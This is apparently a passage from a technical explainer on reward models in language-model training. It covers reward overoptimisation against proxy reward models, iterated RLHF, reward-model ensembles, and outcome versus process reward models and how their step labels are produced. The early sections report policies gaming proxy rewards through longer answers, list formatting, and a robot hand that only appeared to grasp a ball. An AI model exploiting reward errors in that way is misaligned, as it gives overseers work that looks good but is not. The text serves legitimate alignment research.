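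If errors are independent of quality, light-tailed errors do not explain the decline in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, and give an example in which this dependence is enough to undo the gains from selection. In it, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses with quality between −1 and 1, and it makes no errors on other responses. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and their tails are light. Yet almost all the highest scores go to middling responses with large positive errors, because errors that large are more common than quality that high. Selecting hard enough on the proxy therefore returns average quality to its starting level. It would fall below that level only if the errors favoured bad responses, as they would if the reward model gave longer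 answers higher scores and the longest answers were the worst.

### How much gain a set of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues could say that more data helps but not by how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a formula. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√( min(log M, K) )

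They derive it from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a fraction p of those responses is relevant. Neither the choice of pairs to compare nor the starting policy depends on the rewards.

The proof limits the gain in two ways, and the smaller limit applies. The first limit comes from the KL budget. By a standard inequality, a policy within K nats of the start can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound, giving σ√(2K). The second limit comes from the number of comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses are relevant, and a policy can do no better than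 pick the best of these. The highest of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the gain can't exceed roughly σ√(2 log(2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the limit. They use all M comparisons on the pairs within a set of about √(2M) responses, which gives a complete ranking of that set. The policy then draws about e^K relevant responses from the set at random and returns the highest-ranked one, which uses at most K nats. Because log √M is half of log M, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper limit when both budgets are large.

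The formula implies steeply diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons. Ten times as many justify only 2.3 more nats of optimisation. Doubling the attainable gain requires quadrupling log M, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion, if we assume every response is relevant and ignore small constants.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They optimised with best-of-n and with exponential tilting, which applies the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty to the sampled responses. They recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy at any strength of optimisation.

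For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Growth proportional to √M explained 80% and growth proportional to M explained 57%, which rules both out. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is statistically no worse. For the two larger proxies, the version with the square root fit better when the labels were noiseless. With noisy labels, a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the fits were looser and its advantage was less consistent. The data support very slow, logarithmic growth more firmly than the exact √(log M) formula.

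The theory also explains less about overoptimisation than its formula might suggest, because the proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. For such a proxy, the average proxy and gold rewards are equal under every policy, so further optimisation may stop raising the average gold reward but can't lower it. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from reward models that fall short of this ideal.

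Proxy size doesn't appear in the formula because the upper limit holds for every reward model trained on the same comparisons. This seems to conflict with the OpenAI study, in which larger proxies did better, but a larger proxy may get closer to the limit. It may also encode more information about good writing before it is trained on any comparisons, which the theory doesn't account for.

Neither study used human gold labels. In the OpenAI experiments, the gold model and the proxies were all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared errors that would hide some of the over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues made shared errors less likely by using a Llama gold model and Qwen proxies, but they trained no policy and went no further than about 8 nats. Both studies also treated the gold labels as correct by definition, so they couldn't detect failures like the one in OpenAI's early robotics work,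 where a simulated hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

### Fresh labels on new outputs

If the trouble starts when the policy leaves the range of the training data, developers can extend that range. In iterated RLHF they collect new comparisons on the current policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimise again. The reinforcement learning formula gives a rough idea of the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rounds add up to

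R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gain from k rounds over a single round is βd log k. Going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. More rounds do not reduce the shortfall from ordinary noise, which is captured by α.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using small proxy reward models. A 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled 1,000 prompts per round. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, though the gains levelled off after about three. Beyond roughly 200 nats of KL divergence, the first-round policy's gold reward collapsed below zero, while that of the fourth-round policies trained from the original starting point stayed positive. Some overoptimisation remained under every variant.

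The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds. Part of its advantage came from having more data, since the pool was four times as large by the fourth round. But reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, so the source of the labels matters as well as their number.

Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the effects of earlier overoptimisation. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Averaging the old and new policy weights before each round helped overall, but it didn't fix the worst runs. The formula above assumes that distance accumulates from round to round, and Wolf and colleagues found that the policies that accumulated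 distance were the least reliable.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Another approach is to train several reward models and put less trust in a score when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose one response gets scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and a second gets 2.8 from all five models. The first response ranks higher by the mean, 3 to 2.8. The second ranks higher by the lowest score, 2.8 to 2, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.8 to 1.

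A 7-billion-parameter model again supplied the gold labels, and in some experiments the researchers flipped a quarter of them to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious methods avoided overoptimisation entirely, while averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy. Final gold reward was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. PPO still overoptimised somewhat against the cautious ensembles, but a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented this without visibly reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to hurt its final performance.

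Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with reward models trained on real human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Their scores differed much more on the outputs of optimised policies, especially when the reward models came from different language models. The researchers also had to add a term to the training loss to keep scores near zero, because Bradley–Terry scores include an arbitrary constant that would otherwise have made a median or minimum across models meaningless.

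Ensembles of reward models built from different language models worked best. Summaries they chose by best-of-n beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared one language model and 85.3% for single reward models. Coste and colleagues used ensembles that shared one language model, the weaker of the two designs.

Even the more diverse ensembles had errors in common. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries optimised for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post, while those optimised for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. When every member of an ensemble rewards the same habit, there is no disagreement to penalise. The researchers suggest that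 ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses in the training data, but optimisation pushes the policy far away from it, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The same difficulty applies to ensembles that use less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three scoring heads on one shared network, which performed about as well as three separate reward models when measured against a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Sharing the network saves most of the compute, but it also makes the heads even more likely to make the same mistakes. New human labels can correct a mistake that every member of an ensemble shares, if the labellers notice it.

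## What is the difference between scoring outcomes and scoring steps?

The reward models in the experiments above gave each response a single score. A reward model can also score a response piece by piece, which matters most for reasoning, where one wrong line can spoil a page of good ones. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from a label on the finished response, usually whether its final answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a label on each step. For a question q and a solution x with steps x₁ to x_T, *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines them roughly as follows:

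ORM(q, x) = probability that the final answer in x is correct

PRM(q, x₁…xₜ₋₁, xₜ) = probability that step xₜ is correct

An ORM and a PRM differ in the labels they are trained on, not in how many scores they return. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained both kinds to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. At each step, the ORM's label recorded whether the solution's final answer matched the reference answer, while the PRM's label recorded whether all the steps so far were correct.

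### Two models called outcome reward models

Some people use "outcome reward model" for any model that scores a whole response, including preference models like InstructGPT's. In the narrower sense, the term means a verifier, a model that predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct. A verifier learns from individual solutions marked right or wrong, rather than from pairs, and outputs a probability. Its scores are therefore comparable across problems, unlike Bradley–Terry scores. Researchers have also paired right solutions with wrong ones and trained on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert counts the result as a preference model, even though the labels come from checking answers.

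In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built the verifier that later ORMs imitate. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on 7,500 of these problems for only two passes, because its solutions became less varied with longer training. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. They marked each solution by its final answer alone and trained the verifier on the results. For a new problem, the generator wrote another 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With 6 billion parameters each, the generator and verifier together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

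Their verifier makes a prediction after every token, although all the tokens in a solution have the same label. Suppose 100 sampled solutions begin with the same line and 30 of them end with the right answer. The best prediction p after that line minimises the average squared error

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

which gives p = 0.3. Each prediction thus estimates how likely a solution that begins this way is to end correctly, and the prediction at the last token is the score for the whole solution. Cobbe and colleagues call this a token-level value function. It differs from the value function in PPO mainly in its training data, since the verifier learns from a fixed set of solutions and PPO keeps updating its value function as the policy changes.

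They also tried a verifier that predicts only at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, and the token-level verifier overtook it. They suggest that predicting throughout the solution trains the network to assess the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But the end-only verifier performed about as well when trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. The token-level verifier's advantage may therefore have come mostly from overfitting less.

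### Two flawed solutions to one problem

Suppose a question asks for the total price of four pens at $3 each and six notebooks at $5 each, which is $42. Solution A contains two errors that cancel out. Solution B is correct until the last line, which contains an error.

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 3 = 14 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Step 2 | 6 × 5 = 28 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Step 3 | 14 + 28 = 42 | 12 + 30 = 32 |
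| Outcome label, repeated at every token | 1 | 0 |
| Labels for "all steps so far are correct" | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Labels for each step by itself | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

An ORM learns to treat A as a success and B as a failure, including B's two correct multiplications. A PRM learns that A goes wrong immediately and that B goes wrong only at the end. A preference model's label depends on who compares the two. Someone who checks only the total will pick A, but a teacher who reads the working may pick B.

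The last two rows differ at A's third step, which adds 14 and 28 correctly but builds on two mistakes. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) avoids this problem by using labels only up to the first error. A would then have a single label of 0, and B would have 1, 1 and 0. For a ten-step solution, such labels distinguish eleven cases (a first error at any of the ten steps, or no error), while an outcome label distinguishes two. Lightman and colleagues point out that the extra information comes only from incorrect solutions, since both kinds of label show that every step of a correct solution is fine. That is true only if the outcome label reflects the reasoning, which it doesn't for solution A.

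Models do produce solutions like A. In one example from Uesato and colleagues, a model had to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days. It correctly found 6 masks a day, stated that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) checked a sample of right answers by hand and found that flawed steps became more common as the problems got harder.

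A trained ORM may still give solution A a low score. Most solutions that begin with 4 × 3 = 14 end with a wrong total, so the ORM should predict failure after the first line. To score the finished solution highly, it would have to recognise that 42 is correct, which might require solving the problem. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions matched the process labels 85% of the time and its own outcome labels only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising correct steps is easier to learn than working out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. On tasks where bad reasoning often succeeds, training on outcomes would do much less to make an ORM penalise it.

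### Correct, likely to succeed, or making progress

A step score can measure three different properties. Correctness means that the step is valid given the problem and the steps before it, whatever happens next. Likelihood of success is the chance that a particular model will reach the right answer if it continues from that step. The predictions of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier are of this type, and so are the scores of many models called PRMs, whose developers label a step by how often continuations from it succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that such models are really value models. The third property is progress, which Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define as the change in the likelihood of success:

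progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

With some invented numbers, the three can disagree about which step is best:

| Step | Correct? | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the question | Yes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Starts a valid method that the model usually can't finish | Yes | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Finds the key idea but miscopies a number, which the model usually notices later | No | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
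| Takes a valid but needless detour in a nearly finished solution | Yes | 0.90 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

The step with the miscopied number is the only incorrect one, yet it makes the most progress. The detour has the highest chance of success only because the solution was already nearly finished. Restating the question is correct but makes no progress.

Likelihood and progress give the same ranking for steps that continue the same partial solution, because the chance of success before the step is the same for all of them. The rankings can differ when the steps come from different partial solutions, as in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the best few after each step. Setlur and colleagues give an example in which one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another, from a different partial solution, raises it by 0.20. A search that ranks by likelihood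 alone keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one. Keeping the harmful step can still be right, because its partial solution may remain likely to succeed. Setlur and colleagues therefore add the two measures, with a weight on progress.

Likelihood and progress, unlike correctness, also depend on which model continues the solution. A very strong model can succeed after almost any step, so its chances stay near 1 whether the step restates the question or adds a key insight, and neither step counts as progress. A very weak model fails after both. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate model, the prover, chosen so that its success rate differs noticeably between good and bad steps.

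Setlur and colleagues think steps should not be scored on correctness when the aim is to reach a right answer, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there. Zhang and colleagues argue that whether a step is correct is a settled fact, and that mixing in predictions about the future adds noise. The two groups have different uses in mind. Someone searching for an answer can tolerate a wrong step that the model will later repair, but a student reading the solution needs to know that the step is wrong, and a program for finding the first error has to detect it.

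Human step labels can also mix correctness with progress. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, positive if it also moved the solution forward, and negative otherwise. In an early phase, when labellers chose among candidate steps, some solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that made almost no progress. The team later counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions, so steps no longer had to make progress and the scores reflected something close to correctness.

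### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into one number, and the solution it picks can depend on how it combines them. Suppose a long solution has twenty steps that each score 0.97, and a short one has three steps that score 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99. Multiplying the scores favours the short solution, 0.69 to 0.54, but taking the lowest score favours the long one, 0.97 to 0.70.

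| Rule | Long solution | Short solution | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.54 | 0.69 | Short |
| Minimum | 0.97 | 0.70 | Long |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.99 | Short |
| Mean | 0.97 | 0.89 | Long |

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. By the chain rule of probability, this interpretation holds if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, even if errors in different steps are not independent. Labels that stop at the first error suit this well because the model never trains on a step that follows a mistake.

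The product requires accurate scores. If all twenty steps of the long solution are certain to be correct but the PRM gives each one 0.97 instead of 1, the solution loses almost half its score. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against solutions with many steps. The minimum avoids this bias but ignores how many steps are doubtful. Ten steps at 0.70 have the same minimum as one, although their product is only 0.03. The mean can hide a fatal error, since nineteen steps at 1 and one at 0 average 0.95.

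The method of combining step scores into a solution score may matter little in practice. Lightman and colleagues had a process reward model (PRM) choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. With neutral steps counted as positive, it picked a right answer for 78.2% of problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6% using the minimum. With neutral steps counted as negative, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The best and worst of these results differ by only four problems.

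The rule for combining step scores matters more when the scores estimate likelihood of success. A solution to a hard problem might score 0.30 after its first step, 0.60 after the second and 0.95 after the last. All three scores estimate the chance of the same event, each with more of the solution written. Their product (0.17) and their minimum (0.30) both penalise the solution for having looked uncertain early on, whereas the last score takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on success rates, but worse for PRMs trained on judgements of correctness by people or by another language model.

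The last score is also the natural choice for labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, which record whether all steps so far are correct. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of being correct when the earlier steps are correct, the scores are 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. The last score is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying the three scores gives 0.53, which is too low because it counts the doubt about the first step three times.

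Adding up the progress scores for a solution leads back to the last step as well. If Qₜ is the chance of success after step t and Q₀ is the chance before the first step, the sum is

(Q₁ − Q₀) + (Q₂ − Q₁) + … + (Q_T − Q_T₋₁) = Q_T − Q₀

Q₀ is the same for every solution to a given problem, so the sum ranks them exactly as the last score does.

A PRM works much like an ORM when only its score for the last step is used, and Zhang and colleagues note that this departs from its original purpose. Using the lowest step score can have a similar effect. In four of the open PRMs they examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of responses. Much of their ranking therefore depended on the answer, even though this rule is meant to find the weakest step anywhere in the solution.

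### Where one step ends and the next begins

Most PRMs for maths rely on line breaks to separate steps. Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, and Setlur and colleagues split them at every new line. Lightman and colleagues first trained their generator to write one step per line, using only its correct solutions as examples. They intended this training only to teach the format, not to improve the generator's maths.

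Line breaks are a convenient way to mark steps, but one line can contain two inferences, and one long equation can run over several lines. The number of steps also affects the score when step scores are multiplied. If a PRM gives every step 0.99, a solution scores 0.90 when split into ten steps and 0.67 when split into forty. Larger steps make errors harder to locate, and if the whole solution is one step, the PRM only scores the complete response. Very small steps can be impossible to judge. If a step ends at "4 × 3 = 1", the next digit could make the line right or wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptiveStep, which sets step boundaries by the model's confidence instead of by its formatting.

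When a PRM scores code, each step could be a line, a function or part of a written plan. Zheng and colleagues mention work that rewards individual lines, and a system called CodePRM that gets its step labels partly from running code. Whether a line is correct often depends on later lines. Starting a counter at 1 instead of 0 is an error in some programs and necessary in others, so a PRM that has read only the beginning of a program may not have enough information to score that line.

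In a formal proof, a step is naturally a single inference, which proof software can accept or reject. The survey describes a method, FOVER, that uses such software to label steps for PRM training. This gives correctness a precise meaning, but a correct step can still be useless. For example, a prover can rewrite an equation and then rewrite it back, and both steps are correct. When searching for a proof, likelihood of success or progress is therefore more informative than correctness.

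For a model that uses tools, a step is usually an action, such as a search query, a click or a command, together with its result. It is often unclear what makes such a step correct. A search that finds nothing may be a sensible way to rule out a possibility, and a click may be harmless on one page and place an order on another. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists as one drawback of process rewards that they are difficult to define. One response is to score progress. ProgRM, a method in Zheng and colleagues' survey, ties each step's reward to how much of the task is complete. Completion is easy to measure for a form with ten fields but much harder to measure for an open-ended research task.

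## Where do the labels for reasoning steps come from?

A process reward model (PRM) needs a label for every step, but checking a final answer yields only one label per solution. Developers can pay people to read the steps, infer each label from whether a model can still finish the solution correctly from that step, ask a language model to judge, or, in some fields, run a program that checks each inference. These methods differ in cost and in their typical errors, which the PRM learns too.

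### Labels from people

OpenAI had people label the steps in PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Lightman and colleagues showed labellers model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and asked them to mark each step positive, neutral or negative. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative step. The project gathered 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After the researchers removed quality-control items and steps that labellers had been unable to finish, about 800,000 labels remained on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly eleven labels per solution.

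The researchers also selected which solutions people labelled. A PRM learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake, so in each of ten rounds they sampled many solutions per problem, scored them with their best PRM so far, and gave people the highest-scoring ones that ended in a wrong answer. These solutions almost always contain a wrong step that the PRM missed. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the PRM on the latest labels. Only 14% of the solutions in the dataset end in the right answer, but 73% of the labelled steps are correct, because most flawed solutions begin with correct steps.

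Human labels were too expensive for a large test of this strategy, so Lightman and colleagues used their largest PRM to label solutions instead and trained small PRMs on those labels. With a fixed selection model, choosing convincing wrong answers made the labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions at random. When the researchers retrained the selection model between rounds, as they had done with the human labels, the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better.

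People make mistakes through inattention and misunderstanding, so before the main phase labellers had to mark 30 test questions and match the researchers' marks at least 75% of the time. That threshold still allows considerable disagreement. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round and removed labellers whose quality fell too far. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, which helped them catch their own misunderstandings without tying them to one method. They could also tell from the answer whether a solution had gone wrong somewhere, so even these labels were made with knowledge of the outcome.

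### Labels from sampled continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, took people out of the procedure. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, a language model called the completer reads the problem and the solution up to that step, then writes N different endings. A program compares each ending's answer with the reference answer, and the results give one of two labels:

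hard label = 1 if at least one of the N endings is right, otherwise 0

soft label = number of right endings / N

If three of eight endings are right, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight endings per step to label about 440,000 solutions to grade-school and competition problems. They suggest that PRM800K suits other models' solutions less well because all its solutions came from one GPT-4-based generator. Automatic labelling avoids this problem because developers can repeat it for any model.

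A check against 160 hand-marked steps from grade-school solutions found that the hard label was right 86% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four endings per step. Earlier automatic methods, which compared each step with reference solutions, were right 61% to 76% of the time. With a sample of 160, the 86% figure has a margin of error of about five points either way, and the labels may be less accurate on harder problems. Completers also produced more accurate labels when their training data had included the same questions, an advantage they would not have on new problems.

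The main drawback is the amount of computation. At eight endings per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 endings. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* describes OmegaPRM, a method that needs less computation because it looks only for the first error. It samples endings starting from the middle of the solution. If any of them is right, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first half. In one example, 25% of the endings from step 4 succeed, 50% from step 6 and none from step 7, so three checks place the error at step 7. A 16-step solution needs four checks, or 32 endings instead of 128.

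OmegaPRM also stores the endings it samples and searches them for errors. It prioritizes wrong endings that branch off from points where the completer usually succeeds, much as OpenAI prioritized convincing wrong answers. With the same computing budget, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from checking every step. Its developers trained on 1.5 million of OmegaPRM's labels. The binary search assumes that every check is correct, so one misleading result at a midpoint sends the rest of the search into the wrong half.

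### The errors of Monte Carlo labels

Misleading labels are common because a model can recover from a wrong step. Suppose a solution contains the line 4 × 3 = 14, and the completer corrects the mistake in 30% of its endings. The probability that all eight endings fail is 0.7⁸, or about 0.06, so the probability that at least one succeeds and the wrong line gets a hard label of 1 is about 0.94. On hard problems, the completer may fail all eight times after a correct step, which then gets a hard label of 0.

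| Chance that one ending is right | Chance of a hard label of 1, with 4 endings | With 8 endings | With 16 endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

The figures in the table don't depend on whether the step is correct. If the completer reaches the right answer 10% of the time from a wrong step and 10% of the time from a correct one, both steps are equally likely to get a positive label. Sampling more endings gives positive labels to more correct steps in hard problems, but also to more wrong steps. Wang and colleagues saw this in their data, where hard labels became less accurate once they sampled more than four endings.

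A stricter threshold passes fewer wrong steps but rejects more correct ones. If a step needs at least five right endings out of eight, the line 4 × 3 = 14 passes just 6% of the time, but so does a correct step from which the completer succeeds 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8 and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend marking a step as correct if any ending succeeds. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that positive steps with very few successful endings act like mislabelled errors, because those successes are often accidents such as a later correction. Both findings can hold if leaving such steps out of the training data works better than marking them as wrong.

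The label therefore depends on both the step and the completer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this policy-dependent noise. A weak completer may carry the 14 through to a wrong total every time, so the line is correctly labelled 0. A strong completer that rechecks the arithmetic reaches the right total, so the same line is wrongly labelled 1. But if the step is a sound one in a difficult proof of a formula, the strong completer can finish the proof and the step is correctly labelled 1, while the weak one can't and the step is wrongly labelled 0. Using a stronger completer therefore removes some labelling errors and adds others.

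*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from four completers with ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first mistake. Some labels placed the mistake too early, and these came mostly from questions that the completer rarely solved. Others placed it too late. For the stronger Qwen model, these came mostly from questions it usually solved, where it could correct a mistake until more followed. On questions that a completer usually solved, the mistakes it located were mostly near the true ones, and more often late than early.

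To make the labels depend less on the completer, Ding and colleagues divide the success rate after a step by the completer's success rate on the whole question, and cap the result at 1. A step followed by a 30% success rate gets 0.75 if the completer solves the question 40% of the time, but only 0.33 if it solves it 90% of the time. They use these soft labels just before the apparent error, where labels are least reliable, and hard labels elsewhere. The correction helps to distinguish a harmful step from a difficult problem, but it doesn't help detect a mistake that the completer always fixes.

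A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on 197,000 such examples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with errors and solutions without, so a model can't do well by marking every solution correct. The lead came mainly from grade-school problems, where the new PRM scored 80.9 against 68.2. On the two hardest sets it did no better, scoring 45.9 against 50.7 and 44.2 against 44.3. Producing the data took about 375 GPU-hours, which is modest compared with labelling that many examples by hand.

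Sampling also produces wrong labels outside mathematics. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) applies sampling to writing software tests. Its developers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10%. They were reviewing existing labels, and people who label the steps from scratch might disagree with more of them.

### A language model as judge

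A developer can also have a language model look for the mistake in a solution. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution, and told it to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. This method requires one reading per solution instead of eight generated endings per step, and it doesn't need a reference answer.

Judges tend to miss errors. On the hardest problems in ProcessBench, the same model passed 91% of the flawless solutions but found the first error in only 37% of the flawed ones. Judges miss fewer errors as language models improve. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, found 75% of those errors and passed 92% of the flawless solutions.

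A judge also needs a criterion, which is harder to write outside mathematics. *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects, requires a good step to be correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. A step that takes extensive effort to verify counts as bad, even if it is true. Zheng and colleagues describe most of VersaPRM's labels as automatic, with a small manual check.

*PRO-Step* (2026) shows how much the criterion matters. It uses a judge to label the steps of a model that answers questions by searching for information. The developers marked 50 of the model's attempts by hand and agreed with the judge on 84% of the steps. They also audited the judge against a frontier model, measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for final answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the judge had to decide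 whether a passage added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

### Comparing the sources on the same test

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, first trained PRMs on Monte Carlo labels. They generated six to eight solutions for each of about 500,000 questions and sampled eight endings from every step. The resulting PRMs chose worse answers than a simple majority vote, so in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* they compared 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on labels from different sources. They tested how well each PRM picked the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven benchmarks, and how well it located errors in ProcessBench.

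| Source of the labels | Training examples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detection from the least data, even on problems harder than those in MATH. But PRM800K also differs in its questions and in the model that wrote its solutions, so the labels may not explain all of the difference. People also labelled ProcessBench, which may favour a PRM trained on human labels. The judge and the Monte Carlo method, however, labelled the same 860,000 solutions, so the judge's six-point lead must come from the labels.

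The results on OlympiadBench, one of the harder parts of ProcessBench, fit the error analysis. The PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels rejected 59% of the flawless solutions, as expected if correct steps in hard problems were often labelled 0, and found the first error in 13% of the flawed ones. The PRM trained on the judge's labels rejected 3% of the flawless solutions and found the first error in 25% of the flawed ones, so it picked up the judge's tendency to accept wrong steps.

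In the best-of-8 test, the differences are small, and the PRM trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels scores highest. None of the four PRMs beat majority voting, which scores 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this test counts a right answer as a success even if the reasoning is flawed. A PRM is therefore not penalized for overlooking the flaw, and if it catches the flaw, it may choose another solution whose answer is wrong. They also tested PRMs on ProcessBench solutions with right answers but wrong steps. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located 4% of the errors on average, and one trained on PRM800K located 38%.

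Zhang and colleagues conclude that PRMs have shifted towards predicting the outcome. Developers often tune PRMs on best-of-n results, which depend only on final answers, and several open PRMs often give their lowest score to the answer step. Monte Carlo labels also push PRMs towards predicting the outcome. The label for each earlier step is a forecast of the outcome, and the label for the last step is simply the outcome label, because there is nothing left to complete. The evidence that tuning also contributes is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues compared finished models and did not vary the tuning.

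### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

To address this, the Qwen team kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these solutions located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

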